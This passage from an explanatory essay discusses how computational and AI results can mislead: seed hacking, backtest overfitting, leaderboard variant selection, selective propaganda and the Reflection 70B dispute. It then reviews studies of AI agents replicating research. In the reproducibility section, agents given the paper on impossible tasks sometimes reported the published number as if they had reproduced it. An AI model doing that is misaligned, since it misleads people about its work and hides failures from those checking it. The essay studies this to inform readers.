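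A misleading result can also come from lucky random draws. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the term "seed hacking" for selecting the few seeds that make a new method look better than an old one. Rerunning the program would expose this only if the rerun used fresh seeds instead of the published ones.

Investment firms face this problem when they test a trading strategy on old prices, which they call a backtest. A common score for a strategy is its Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the yearly returns. A useless strategy has a true ratio of 0, but over a few years it may do better by luck. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, work out how many variants it takes to produce an impressive score.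 From their formula, the best of N useless variants, tested on y years of data, will on average have a ratio of about

[(1 − γ) · Z(1 − 1/N) + γ · Z(1 − 1/(N · e))] ÷ √y

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. For 45 variants the part in square brackets is about 2.24. Dividing it by √5 gives a ratio of 1.0 from five years of data, which would look respectable to many investors even though none of the 45 strategies works. With only two years of data, seven variants are enough.

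Bailey and colleagues add that analysts rarely report how many variants they tried, so investors can't tell how much of a good backtest is luck. They also found that under some conditions, investors should expect the selected strategy to lose money afterward.

Companies that build AI models have had a similar opportunity on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To see how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two.

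Researchers dispute how much this inflates scores. Singh and colleagues estimate a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that their simulation did not use the Arena's scoring method and that the true effect is about a tenth as large. The duplicate scores had margins of error of about ±21 points. If those are 95% margins, the formula above implies that the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is genuine.

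LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias fades quickly as people cast new votes on the released model. That is a sound defense of scores that include enough new votes, and LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 had come in. But recalculating the score from the old votes would not remove the bias. The software developer Simon Willison also complained that hiding the rejected scores deprives the public of useful information about the companies.

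### Genuine studies, selectively passed on

Other people may have published the 39 failures, but someone who wants to mislead can draw attention only to the results that suit him.

In 1953 American tobacco companies, facing new evidence that smoking causes cancer, set out to create doubt about it. The following year their research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized favorable studies and questioned the others. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway documented this campaign. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses an agent-based model to test whether such a strategy could work without any false data.

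Scientists in the model compare two treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 55% or 45%. Each round goes as follows:

1. Scientists who think B is probably better try it on a fixed number of patients, while the others use A and learn nothing new about B.
2. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and all of them update their beliefs.
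3. Policy makers, who start out doubting B and do no research, hear the results of some of the scientists.
4. A propagandist who can see every result sends the policy makers only those in which B worked less than half the time.
5. The policy makers update their beliefs on everything they have received.

All updates follow Bayes' rule, the method the hospital's neighbor used for the 41-minute figure. If B works for x of n patients, a policy maker multiplies her odds that B is better by

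(0.55 ÷ 0.45)²ˣ⁻ⁿ

Suppose 20 scientists each try B on ten patients. About 26% of such studies, or five of the 20, will find by chance that B worked for fewer than five patients. A policy maker who starts with a 25% belief in B hears directly from ten of the scientists, who report that B worked for 55 of their 100 patients. This multiplies her odds by 7.4 and raises her belief to 71%. Then the propagandist sends her the five unfavorable studies, in which B worked for 17 of 50 patients. These divide her odds by about 25 and lower her belief to 9%. If she had heard from all 20 scientists and nobody else, and B had worked for 110 of their 200 patients, her belief would have reached 95%.

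The propagandist has invented nothing, and anyone who recalculated the five studies from their data would confirm the results. Repeating one of the studies with ten new patients would reveal more, because the new result would favor A only about 26% of the time.

In many of their simulations, Weatherall and colleagues found that the scientists all came to favor B while the policy makers became nearly certain of A. Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists, when B's advantage was larger and when each study had more patients. Adding scientists did not generally help a policy maker who listened to a fixed number of them, because the extra scientists also produced more misleading results for the propagandist to use.

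The researchers also modeled a propagandist who runs his own honest studies and publishes only those that favor A. He does best when each study is as small as possible. If he can afford to test 1,000 patients, he can run 1,000 studies with one patient each and publish the roughly 450 in which B failed. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly favor B and leave him with nothing to publish. But passing on other people's results was often more effective as well as cheaper, especially when many scientists were doing small studies. A well-meaning journalist who always reported one study from each side never reversed the policy makers' progress toward the truth, but could slow it considerably.

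These findings assume that policy makers take every result at face value and never ask what the propagandist left out. If they knew how he selected studies, the ones he sent would have much less effect. In the model, a study also counts twice if a policy maker hears of it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the overall pattern remained. They averaged up to 1,000 runs for each setting, leaving out the runs (at most 10% of the total) in which the scientists themselves settled on A.

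### A model that only its author can run

Testers sometimes can't get the program and must send their inputs to a server the author controls. If the hospital offered its simulation only through a website, the site could return a stored answer of 41 minutes, and every visitor would reproduce the published number. Testers who tried other inputs would learn more, but they still couldn't tell which program produced the answers.

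A similar doubt arose over Reflection 70B, an AI language model that Matt Shumer, head of the startup OthersideAI, announced in September 2024 as "the world's top open-source model." He said he had made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 to check its own answers. Anyone could download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But VentureBeat (2024) reported that when the testing organization Artificial Analysis tried the public version on a standard set of exam questions, it scored lower than Llama 3.1.

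Shumer said something had gone wrong when he uploaded the weights and the internal version was better. He gave Artificial Analysis access to that version through a private API, which let it send questions to a server and receive answers. The private version did better than the public one, though not as well as he had claimed. Artificial Analysis said it could not "independently verify exactly what we were testing." Newly uploaded weights then did significantly worse than the private version, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).

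Users also found signs that the server sometimes passed questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, the testers had measured a rival company's model. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and ran the server, denied this. Shumer apologized on 10 September and said he had got ahead of himself. He had also invested in Glaive. VentureBeat reported that he had not mentioned the investment at the launch, though he said he had disclosed it earlier.

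About a month after the launch, Chaudhary published a post-mortem with the weights, the training data and the code for training and testing. VentureBeat reported his explanation that a bug in the testing code had inflated some of the scores. The corrected score fell from 79.7% to 70.8% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and from 99.2% to 95.2% on GSM8K, a set of easier ones. Two of the other four scores fell slightly and two rose slightly. Chaudhary said he could reproduce some of the odd behavior that had made people suspect Claude was involved, but that he had never used Claude's API. He and Shumer admitted they had released the model too hastily, and Shumer accepted that it had not achieved the scores he first reported.

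The release let outsiders test the October files without trusting anyone's server, but it could not show what the server had been running in September. One critic pointed out that Chaudhary had had enough time to train a new model that imitated the suspicious behavior. No evidence has emerged that he did, but a later release can't rule it out.

Researchers have since developed ways to test whether a company is serving the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) frames the problem as comparing the probability distribution of answers the advertised model would give to a set of questions with the distribution the server returns. A single answer rarely shows which model is being served, since either the advertised model or a substitute might have written it.

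*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method for calculating how surprising each returned answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Harmless changes in settings tend to shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that remain surprising whatever the setting. The tests covered 143,955 responses from honest servers and from servers running substitutes. But the method needs a reliable copy of the advertised model, and no outsider had one for Reflection in September 2024 because the dispute was about which weights were the real ones.

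### Conclusions that go beyond the model

Everything up to the last number can be sound and the sentence that follows it still be wrong. Suppose the hospital announces that closing one department "will not harm patients" because the average wait will be 41 minutes. In the queue model above, the chance of waiting longer than t minutes is

ρ · e^(−(1 − ρ) · t ÷ s)

At 6.25 minutes per patient, about 7% of patients, or 14 a day, would wait more than two hours. The model also leaves out the longer ambulance journeys to the remaining department. A replication would confirm the 41-minute figure, and readers might take that as support for the announcement too.

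Pfleiderer describes how this happens in economics. Someone builds what he calls a bookshelf model, which explores what follows from certain assumptions. Other people then cite it as showing that its conclusion is true, without mentioning the assumptions. Pfleiderer calls the model a chameleon when people use it to draw conclusions about the real economy even though its assumptions have only a doubtful connection to that economy. In the passage that Foss quotes, the assumptions are "not so unrealistic that they would be dismissed out of hand," which helps to explain why readers accept them.

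For example, the tobacco model builds on simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which groups of scientists reached the truth more often when each shared results with fewer colleagues, because they were less likely to settle on a wrong answer too early. Someone could reproduce this result exactly and conclude that scientists should communicate less. But later simulations by Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues showed that the effect occurs only when the problem is hard, for example because there are few scientists or little data. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner also found that closely connected groups do better when a propagandist feeds them biased results.

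Weatherall and colleagues are more careful about their own model. They write that modeling alone can't establish that the tobacco companies' campaign delayed regulation, and they rely on Oreskes and Conway's historical evidence for that. They also say that if such strategies worked in the past, they are very likely to work now. This may be true, but it is a judgment about people and institutions today, and they didn't test it in their simulations.

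### Is a failed replication a sign of dishonesty?

An honest model can also fail replication. Macy and Sato's model of trust failed its first replication partly because of an undocumented rule, and nobody showed that they meant to deceive anyone. How much a failure should raise suspicion depends on how common deceit is and how often honest work fails. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the actual rates for computational models.

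| Explanation | Share of all models | Chance that a replication fails | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | 5% | 90% | 11% |
| Honest error | 25% | 95% | 56% |
| Sound model, imperfect description | 70% | 20% | 33% |

The share of failures that involve deceit is

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.045 ÷ 0.4225 ≈ 0.11

A failed replication therefore roughly doubles the probability of deceit, from 5% to 11%, but about eight failures in nine still involve no deceit. A third of them come from sound models whose descriptions left something out.

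The 90% figure assumes that deceivers invent their output. If they all falsified their inputs or used the methods described above, their replications would fail only 20% of the time, like those of sound models, and deceit would account for only 2.6% of failures. A failed replication would then lower the probability of deceit.

The replicators can learn more by asking for the original program and files. Suppose that authors who made an honest mistake, or whose description was incomplete, can supply a program that produces the published numbers 80% of the time, whereas authors who invented their output can do so only 10% of the time. With the figures in the table, the probability of deceit falls from 11% to about 1.5% if they supply such a program, and rises to about 35% if they do not, so an honest explanation is still more likely.

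In the Reflection dispute, one critic publicly accused Shumer of fraud three days after the launch. The missed scores were weak evidence of fraud, since a bug in the testing code could explain them. Such a bug would not have produced the signs of Claude in the server's answers, so those were stronger evidence. Chaudhary replied that he could reproduce some of this behavior, which offers an innocent explanation if the model he released in October was the one people had been testing in September.

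## Why are most models never replicated, and can AI agents do the work?

Most models have never been replicated because nobody has tried. Wilensky and Rand wrote in 2007 that, apart from a few "classic" models, most agent-based models had never been replicated by anyone but their developers. Ten years later, *Replicating complex agent based models, a formidable task* (Donkin, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) still called replication rare.

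Those are experts' judgments. Janssen (2017), in *The Practice of Archiving Model Code of Agent-Based Models*, instead counted published code, which is easier to find. Of 2,367 articles from 1990 to 2014 that reported results from agent-based models, only 236 (10%) gave readers access to the code. Another 69 had links that were dead or required a password. The share with accessible code was rising and reached about 15% in 2014. It ranged from 42% in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* to none of the 103 articles in *Physica A*.

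These figures probably understate how much code a replicator could get today, because they are more than a decade old and some authors would have sent their code on request. A replicator without the code would have to work from the description, but only 6.7% of the articles used the ODD format, and about half did not name the software.

### Why so few people try

Replication takes time and money. Rebuilding a fairly simple model took 2 to 12 days in the 18-model experiment. Even a rerun costs an average of $365 per study at ten leading economics journals and about $750 per article at the American Economic Association, according to *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026).

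Replication also earns little credit. Huang and Cetinkaya (2026) list a lack of recognition and rewards among the main obstacles for people who replicate simulations. Authors have a similar problem. Cleaning up and documenting code takes time, and Janssen argues that universities and funders need to reward it. Public funding made little difference in his survey, where fewer than 15% of articles funded by the US National Science Foundation came with code.

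A modeler might still rebuild someone else's model to extend it, but this may be uncommon. Janssen found 2,704 citations among the 2,367 articles in his set, so on average each article cited only about one other.

Replicators may also come into conflict with the original authors. The Princeton team waited years for Berkeley's water simulation code, and journals rejected several of Baggerly and Coombes's letters about Duke. These disputes are well known because they were unusually bitter, so we can't tell from them how often conflict occurs. But a young researcher who has heard of them may choose a safer project.

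### What the lack of a replication tells a reader

A reader who finds no replication of a model has learned very little about it. Suppose that 60% of models are sound, that someone publishes a successful replication of 5% of the sound ones, and that nobody ever does so for an unsound one. The probability that a model without a published success is sound is then

(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.59

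which is only about one percentage point lower than before. The lack of a replication means more if many people had a reason to check the model, or if the authors refused requests for their code.

Published replications are also a selected sample. People tend to replicate models that are famous, that they want to build on, or that are simple enough to finish, and then they decide whether to publish. A failure to match a famous result is news, which makes it more likely to be published. But a replicator who gets a different answer may suspect her own program and give up, so some failures go unreported.

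Suppose 60 of 100 replication attempts succeed. If replicators publish half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, readers see 20 failures and 6 successes, a success rate of 23%. If those fractions are reversed, readers see a success rate of 88%. Readers can't tell from published replications alone which rate is closer to the truth.

Some replications are hard to classify as successes or failures. *Replication of an agent-based model using the Replication Standard* describes a replication of a suburban sprawl model that achieved relational equivalence. The replicators also found and corrected problems in the original model, and the improved model qualitatively supported the original results.

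### AI systems that rerun existing code

An AI agent is a language model that can open files, write and run programs, and respond to the results without a person directing each step. Agents could remove some of these obstacles because they don't depend on credit or on good relations with the original authors.

Brodeur and colleagues ran their experiment between February and November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models had overtaken by the time the study was published in June 2026. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that worked without AI, used ChatGPT as an assistant, or let ChatGPT lead. Each team had seven hours to rerun selected results from a social-science article, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. Members of the AI-led teams could not read the article, code or data themselves and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

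| | No AI | AI as assistant | AI in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error is one that could in theory affect the claim the team was testing. Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI. Teams were assigned at random, so ChatGPT probably caused the difference, though the experiment can't show how. The two groups reproduced results about equally often, so a reader who knew only that a team had succeeded would not have noticed the difference in errors found.

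Newer agents are much better at reruns. In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from early 2026, on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Apart from ten tasks with missing data, they included only results that had matched the published ones in three manual runs, so any failure on those tasks was the agent's fault. Claude got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex 62.1%, even though Codex had extra guidance. Claude got every task right for 78% of the papers. It also fixed every missing software package and wrong file path that would have stopped the code from running.

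In the ten tasks with missing data, the agents should have concluded that they could not reproduce the result. Both did so every time when they had only the code and data. When they also had the published paper, Claude did so 63% of the time and Codex 90%. In the other cases the agents tended to report the number from the paper, which would look to an outsider like a successful rerun.

The researchers then told the agents to look for defensible approaches that came closest to the published results, again with the paper available. On the impossible tasks, Codex fell to 60%. Claude scored 70%, no worse than with the paper but without this instruction, so seeing the published results seems to be what lowered Claude's score. With ten tasks and three runs of each, these percentages are rough.

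### AI systems that write new code

Re-implementation is harder to automate, because a program can run without errors and still follow the wrong rules. Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?*, gave 17 language models dating from July 2024 to May 2025 a complete ODD description of a predator-prey simulation designed for testing replications. Each model tried six times to write the program in Python, without being able to run its code or search the web. The researchers ran each working program 30 times with each of two sets of parameter values and compared its output with the original's.

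Only 20 of the 102 attempts matched the original under both sets of values. GPT-4.1 succeeded all six times and Claude 3.7 Sonnet four times, while 11 of the language models never did. Another 15 programs ran to the end without an error message but gave wrong results. Three of these failed only under the second set of values, so someone who tested just the first set would have accepted them. The language models may have succeeded partly because their training data included programs for this simulation, which people had published years earlier.

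Few published models come with such a complete description. In *VISA*, Zhou He (2026) proposes a format for describing an agent-based model in eight linked tables. A program checks the tables against 19 rules, and an AI system then writes the code. He tried the format on three models by other people and reproduced two. The third relied on a commercial software library and on data he could not get. He designed the format, so other people still need to test it.

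*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordinary published descriptions of data analyses rather than simulations. The researchers chose 48 articles in economics and political science whose analyses people had already rerun successfully. The agents received the original data, a summary of the methods written by another AI system, and the results tables with every number removed. The researchers hid the numbers because agents in early versions of the test had often copied them.

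They tested seven combinations of an AI model and the software that lets it act, using GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5. The agents estimated coefficients, the numbers that give the size and direction of an effect. Between 75% and 91% of these had the same sign as the published ones, depending on the combination. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. For the best combination, which used GPT-5.4, more than 80% of the coefficients fell within the published margin of error. These percentages exclude coefficients the agents failed to produce, about 14% for the best combination.

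Kohler and colleagues used another AI system to trace the causes of the mismatches, and it attributed the largest group to vague or inaccurate descriptions in the articles. For example, one article omitted the numeric code for Democrats in the data. One agent assumed it was 100, and another correctly assumed it was 200. Human auditors checked 49 of these attributions and confirmed 33, so the share of mismatches caused by the articles rather than the agents is uncertain.

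The same agent can also give different answers when it repeats a task. When two of the agents repeated their work on 20 of the articles, their results differed by more than the published margin of error in 25% to 32% of the comparisons between runs. A mismatch from a single AI re-implementation is therefore weak evidence against a published number.

### AI systems that raise objections

Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, had an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 try to replicate 111 physics papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. The agent had two to four hours per paper to read it, set up the calculations from scratch, run them and compare the results. It came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of 571 claims. However, the agent chose which claims to attempt, and it used the same program as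 the original researchers, so a bug in Quantum ESPRESSO would have affected both results.

Huang had not asked for criticism, but the agent raised 88 substantive concerns about 47 of the papers (42%). For example, it calculated a gap of 429 millielectronvolts between two energy levels in tungsten disulfide, while the paper reported 571. Experiments give 400 to 410, so the agent was probably right.

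By Huang's count, 85 of the 88 concerns (96.6%) emerged only after the agent had run a calculation. Huang sorted them with a keyword program and checked a sample by hand. When other AI judges sorted all 88 without seeing the original labels, the share fell to 71.6%, because they counted a concern as found by reading if the agent's notes already contained its substance. Both checks tested only when a concern arose, and Huang reports no expert review of whether all 88 were correct.

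When the agent repeated 12 papers on a second computer, its substantive concerns overlapped in kind with those from the first run for only five papers. In a separate, more detailed test, an agent wrote a six-page critique of a paper on very small transistors, and a reviewer found that the agent had misinterpreted some of its own calculations.

Preparing that test took Huang and the agent about a week, mostly because one of the programs was out of date. At one point several bugs partly canceled each other out for the published transistor design, so some results looked nearly right. Huang and the agent noticed the bugs only when they tried other designs. Someone who had stopped at the first good match would have reported a successful replication.

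The newest of these studies, *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026), did include some expert review. The researchers gave 20 published studies based on a US cancer registry to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent wrote its own analysis code with access to the papers and reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims. Of the 420 claims it could not reproduce, 212 depended on unavailable data, and the researchers attributed only 48 to the agent's mistakes.

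Liu and colleagues also had an AI system try other defensible analyses on the 579 findings that the agent had fully reproduced. The system flagged 55 of them as depending on a choice that could seriously change a conclusion. Experts reviewed ten of the flags, rejected nine, and found that one needed further review. Huang's 88 concerns came from a different model and field, so their accuracy may differ, but this result is a reason not to treat the 42% as a rate of faulty papers.

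### What cheap replication changes for a non-specialist

Developers have since released stronger AI models than any of those tested, so current systems would probably succeed more often. Most of the evidence comes from analyses of survey and economic data, and only Fachada et al. and He tested AI on agent-based models.

If agents do become reliable at replicating simulations, the lack of a replication will tell readers more than it does now. Suppose that agents checked nearly everything, and that 90% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones had a published match. If 60% of all models are sound, the probability that a model without a match is sound would be

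(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.16

instead of 0.59. Someone could also run agents on every model in a journal, including those that nobody finds interesting, and publish all the outcomes. Readers would then have a success rate that did not depend on what replicators chose to study or report.

More frequent checks would also strengthen deterrence. In the earlier example, the penalty had to be at least 39 times the benefit of cheating because people checked only one paper in 20. If agents checked every paper and still caught half of the manipulated ones, a penalty equal to the benefit would be enough.

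When replication takes little effort, a modeler can also more easily attempt it many times in private and publish only a success. Many replications by similar AI systems may provide little more evidence than one, because the systems tend to make the same mistakes.

Agents that receive falsified data will reproduce the false result, just as people do. In the Duke case, an agent might have compared the leukemia file with the public records in much less than the 1,500 hours that Baggerly and Coombes spent on their checks, but it could not have obtained the cisplatin measurements in Duke's laboratories.

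The resident in the hospital example could soon get a replication without waiting for a university team to take an interest, by giving an agent the published description and asking what average wait it gets. She should not tell the agent that the hospital's answer was 41 minutes, since it might steer toward that number or repeat it. If the agent got 55 minutes instead, she would still need someone with expertise to find out why.

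## What else can a non-specialist ask for besides replication?

Most people who check a weather forecast don't know whether anyone has ever rebuilt the program behind it. They trust it somewhat because they have seen how earlier forecasts turned out. This is sensible, but it seems to conflict with the claim that non-specialists should trust a model mainly when outsiders have reproduced its results. That claim holds only if other grounds for trust, such as a track record, are weaker than replication or harder for a non-specialist to use.

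### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, set out a theory that gives replication no special place. They call it computational reliabilism. It adapts Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. One good cup may be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. Applied to simulations, the principle is:

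If S's belief in p results from m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p is justified.

Here S is a person and p is a statement about the simulation's results, such as "the average wait will be 41 minutes." S doesn't have to follow the calculation, so the principle also covers simulations too long for anyone to follow.

Under Goldman's original theory, S could be justified without knowing why the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek also want people who call a simulation reliable to give reasons, and they name four sources for these:

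1. verification and validation
2. robustness analysis, which compares different models of the same thing and looks for results they share
3. a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, meaning the past record of the techniques used to build the model
4. expert knowledge

They consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself, because it can be idiosyncratic, and consider verification and validation stronger. The list does not include replication, although re-implementing a program is one way to verify it. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) does mention replicability, but only as one of many signs of reliability, alongside debate and testing.

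Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that a simulation can't be equally reliable for everyone, because people form different beliefs from the same output. A manager who reads "41 minutes" as the average wait may be right, while a patient who expects to wait about 41 minutes herself will often be wrong.

### What an outsider can see

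The resident can find out that the hospital's modelers tested their program and compared its output with last year's waits, but not whether the tests were demanding. She can see that several models agree, but not whether they differ in ways that matter. This is hard to judge in Durán and Formanek's own example, where two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak. Durán and Formanek take this as good reason to believe that the models capture the real timing, but both simulations used the same starting conditions, which may explain some of the agreement.

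The history of modeling techniques is also known only to specialists. But anyone can compare a model's own past forecasts with events if someone has published both. The resident can see experts' credentials but, like other novices, has difficulty judging what they say.

A critic can therefore object that computational reliabilism makes the non-specialist rely on the same experts she could not assess. Durán and Formanek don't fully answer this objection. They say that each source of reliability must itself be reliable, and admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

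The best reply comes from Schmidt and Blatt, who argue that most people should rely on certifiers, institutions that assess systems by recognized standards and are scrutinized by other experts. Certifiers would need a list of the system's main parts, design choices and expected problems. The resident would still depend on experts, but she would judge an institution with many past decisions instead of one unfamiliar model. They add that this works only where people are free to expose a certifier's misconduct.

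Certification can fail if the modeler pays the certifier, as the banks paid S&P, or decides what the certifier sees, as Duke did with its reviewers. A certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it, so the resident should ask which checks the certifier made. Five checks address failures that replication misses.

### Tracing the data to their source

Tracing catches false or incomplete inputs. An auditor picks records at random from the model's data file and compares them with the originals, preferably ones that somebody else holds. If a share f of the records is false, the chance that a sample of n records from a large file includes at least one of them is

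1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The Duke file had reversed labels for 24 of its 133 patients. Checking 15 randomly chosen patients against MD Anderson's own list would have had about a 96% chance of exposing at least one reversal. If only 1% of the records in a large file are false, a sample of about 300 is needed for the same chance of finding one.

The auditor should also start from the original records and check that they appear in the file, because a sample drawn from the file can't reveal records that never reached it. A check that started from the published totals would not have found England's missing COVID-19 cases.

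Some faults in the data can be found without the original records. *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials*, a set of guidelines for models like Duke's, recommends looking for impossible combinations, such as a cancer that returns after the patient's death. Two nearly identical gene profiles may mean that one patient appears twice. The Institute of Medicine recommended in 2012 that researchers put their data in a database that someone else manages, which would make it harder to change the data unnoticed.

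A forger can defeat tracing by falsifying the original record or by choosing which records the auditor sees, so an original record that only the suspect has handled is weak evidence.

### Fixing the model before the test

A model can overfit, meaning that it learns chance patterns in the data used to build it and then fails on new data. The Institute of Medicine's remedy is to "lock down" the model, which means that its developers record every step and stop changing it, and then to test it on independent samples. Where feasible, the developers should not know the outcomes until they have made their predictions. Testing this way also catches people who adjust a model to known answers or try many variants and report the best.

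*Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials* gives six conditions for the strictest version of such a test:

1. The developers fix the whole model, including how it prepares the data, and choose the measure of success in advance.
2. The test samples come from a different time or place.
3. A laboratory measures them at a different time, or a different laboratory does so, using the same method.
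4. The developers see none of the test data.
5. Nobody changes the test data in response to the model's performance.
6. Nobody adjusts the model after seeing how it did on any part of the test.

The hospital's modelers could give their finished program to a third party, who would run it on records from another hospital that has already closed a department. The modelers would learn the actual waits only after the third party had published the program's predictions.

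People can break these rules without intending to. For example, researchers may use data from all the patients to choose the most informative genes, and only then set some patients aside for the test. According to *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials*, this can inflate a model's apparent accuracy almost as much as testing it on the data used to build it. Others leave out awkward cases or, as in Duke's lung cancer study, get a second attempt after the first has failed.

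A flaw in the test data can also produce a false success. If a laboratory processes samples from patients who responded to a drug in one batch and samples from the rest in another, a model may learn to recognize the batch instead of the drug response. Hiding the outcomes from the modelers does not help if the person who holds the outcomes has falsified them.

The Institute of Medicine's committee believed that its recommendations could have prevented the problems at Duke. But it noted that funders had generally not paid for confirmation studies because they didn't regard such studies as original science.

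### Forecasts recorded in advance

A non-specialist can also ask for a dated public forecast. Nobody can fit a model to an outcome that hasn't happened yet, and a non-specialist can check the forecast themselves. It needs to state exactly what will happen, by when, and how to measure it.

A record of accurate forecasts means little if the forecasts were easy. One way to measure this is to compare the model with a simple rule, such as "the same as this month last year":

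skill = 1 − (average error of the model ÷ average error of the simple rule)

If the model misses by 4 minutes on average and the simple rule by 10, the model's skill is 0.6. If waits hardly change and the simple rule also misses by 4 minutes, the skill is 0.

A forecaster can cheat by recording many forecasts and showing only the good ones. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so anyone who privately deposits all of them with a notary can later produce a perfect set. A public register that keeps every forecast prevents this. If the forecasts are about a hospital's waiting times, the hospital could also change how it measures them, so somebody else should do the measuring.

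Durán discusses Humphreys's objection that a single error can be serious enough that people should stop calling a program reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. For example, a face recognition program with an excellent record might identify an innocent person as a criminal.

Durán replies that the error may be bad luck, and suggests running the program again independently. If the same serious error recurs, the fault is probably systematic, and people should find out which of their grounds for trust was inadequate, incorrect or missing. A good record, for example, can be inadequate when a program is used in new conditions. The Ariane 5 rocket reused software that had a good record on Ariane 4, which flew differently. Ariane 5's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the space the software allowed, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996.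 A face recognition program with a good record may also fail when people start wearing masks.

Durán's reply explains how to respond after an error, but not how to predict which change in conditions will cause one. A short record is also weak evidence about rare errors. If a model had a 12% chance of a disastrous miss each month, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 24 months without one.

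### Letting outsiders change the assumptions

A non-specialist can also ask for a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a model's results change when its inputs are varied. It exposes assumptions that a modeler chose to get a particular answer, provided that outsiders decide which inputs to vary and by how much. A sensitivity analysis of CovidSim revealed far more uncertainty than rerunning the program had.

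The textbook queue model shows why outsiders should vary inputs together as well as separately. These are its average waits when the number of patients and the time each one takes are at the hospital's values or 4% higher:

| | 6.25 minutes per patient | 6.50 minutes per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 200 patients a day | 41 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 208 patients a day | 58 minutes | 100 minutes |

Each change alone adds less than 20 minutes, but both together add 59. A modeler who reported only the separate effects would make the forecast look much safer than it is.

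He could also restrict outsiders to narrow ranges, or let them vary the numbers but not the rules. Durán and Formanek agree with the philosopher Michael Weisberg that robustness analysis should change a model's structure as well as its parameters. In the hospital's case, that might mean letting patients give up and go home. Outsiders can abuse the method too, since absurd inputs will make almost any model look useless.

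### A critic who wants to find fault

A critic can look for any kind of failure, including a conclusion that goes beyond what the model supports, whereas the other safeguards detect only particular kinds. The critic needs free access to the data, code and records, and a reason to keep looking. For the hospital, the critic could be the ambulance workers' union or the neighboring hospital that would receive the extra patients.

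A critic who finds nothing provides strong evidence for the model only if he would probably have found a real fault. Suppose a determined critic establishes a serious fault in 80% of unsound models and wrongly appears to establish one in 10% of sound models. If he finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4.5, which would raise the resident's confidence from 60% to 87%. For a friendly reviewer with rates of 20% and 2%, the ratio is about 1.2, and her confidence would rise only to 65%. These rates are invented, but they show why it matters who examined the model.

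Critics also need some power, which the National Cancer Institute had over Duke as a funder. Goldberg and colleagues reported that in May 2010 the institute had Duke's lung cancer predictor removed from a trial planned for 1,525 patients because it could not confirm that the predictor was useful. For critics without such power, the Institute of Medicine recommended that every research institution name an official to handle serious criticism, and said that an outside body may have to investigate if the institution has too much at stake.

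A modeler can defeat this safeguard by hiring the critic, withholding files from him or making him sign a confidentiality agreement. A critic who gains from finding faults may also exaggerate or invent them. The resident should give most weight to faults that the modelers admit or a third party confirms.

### A replicated model and a model with a good record

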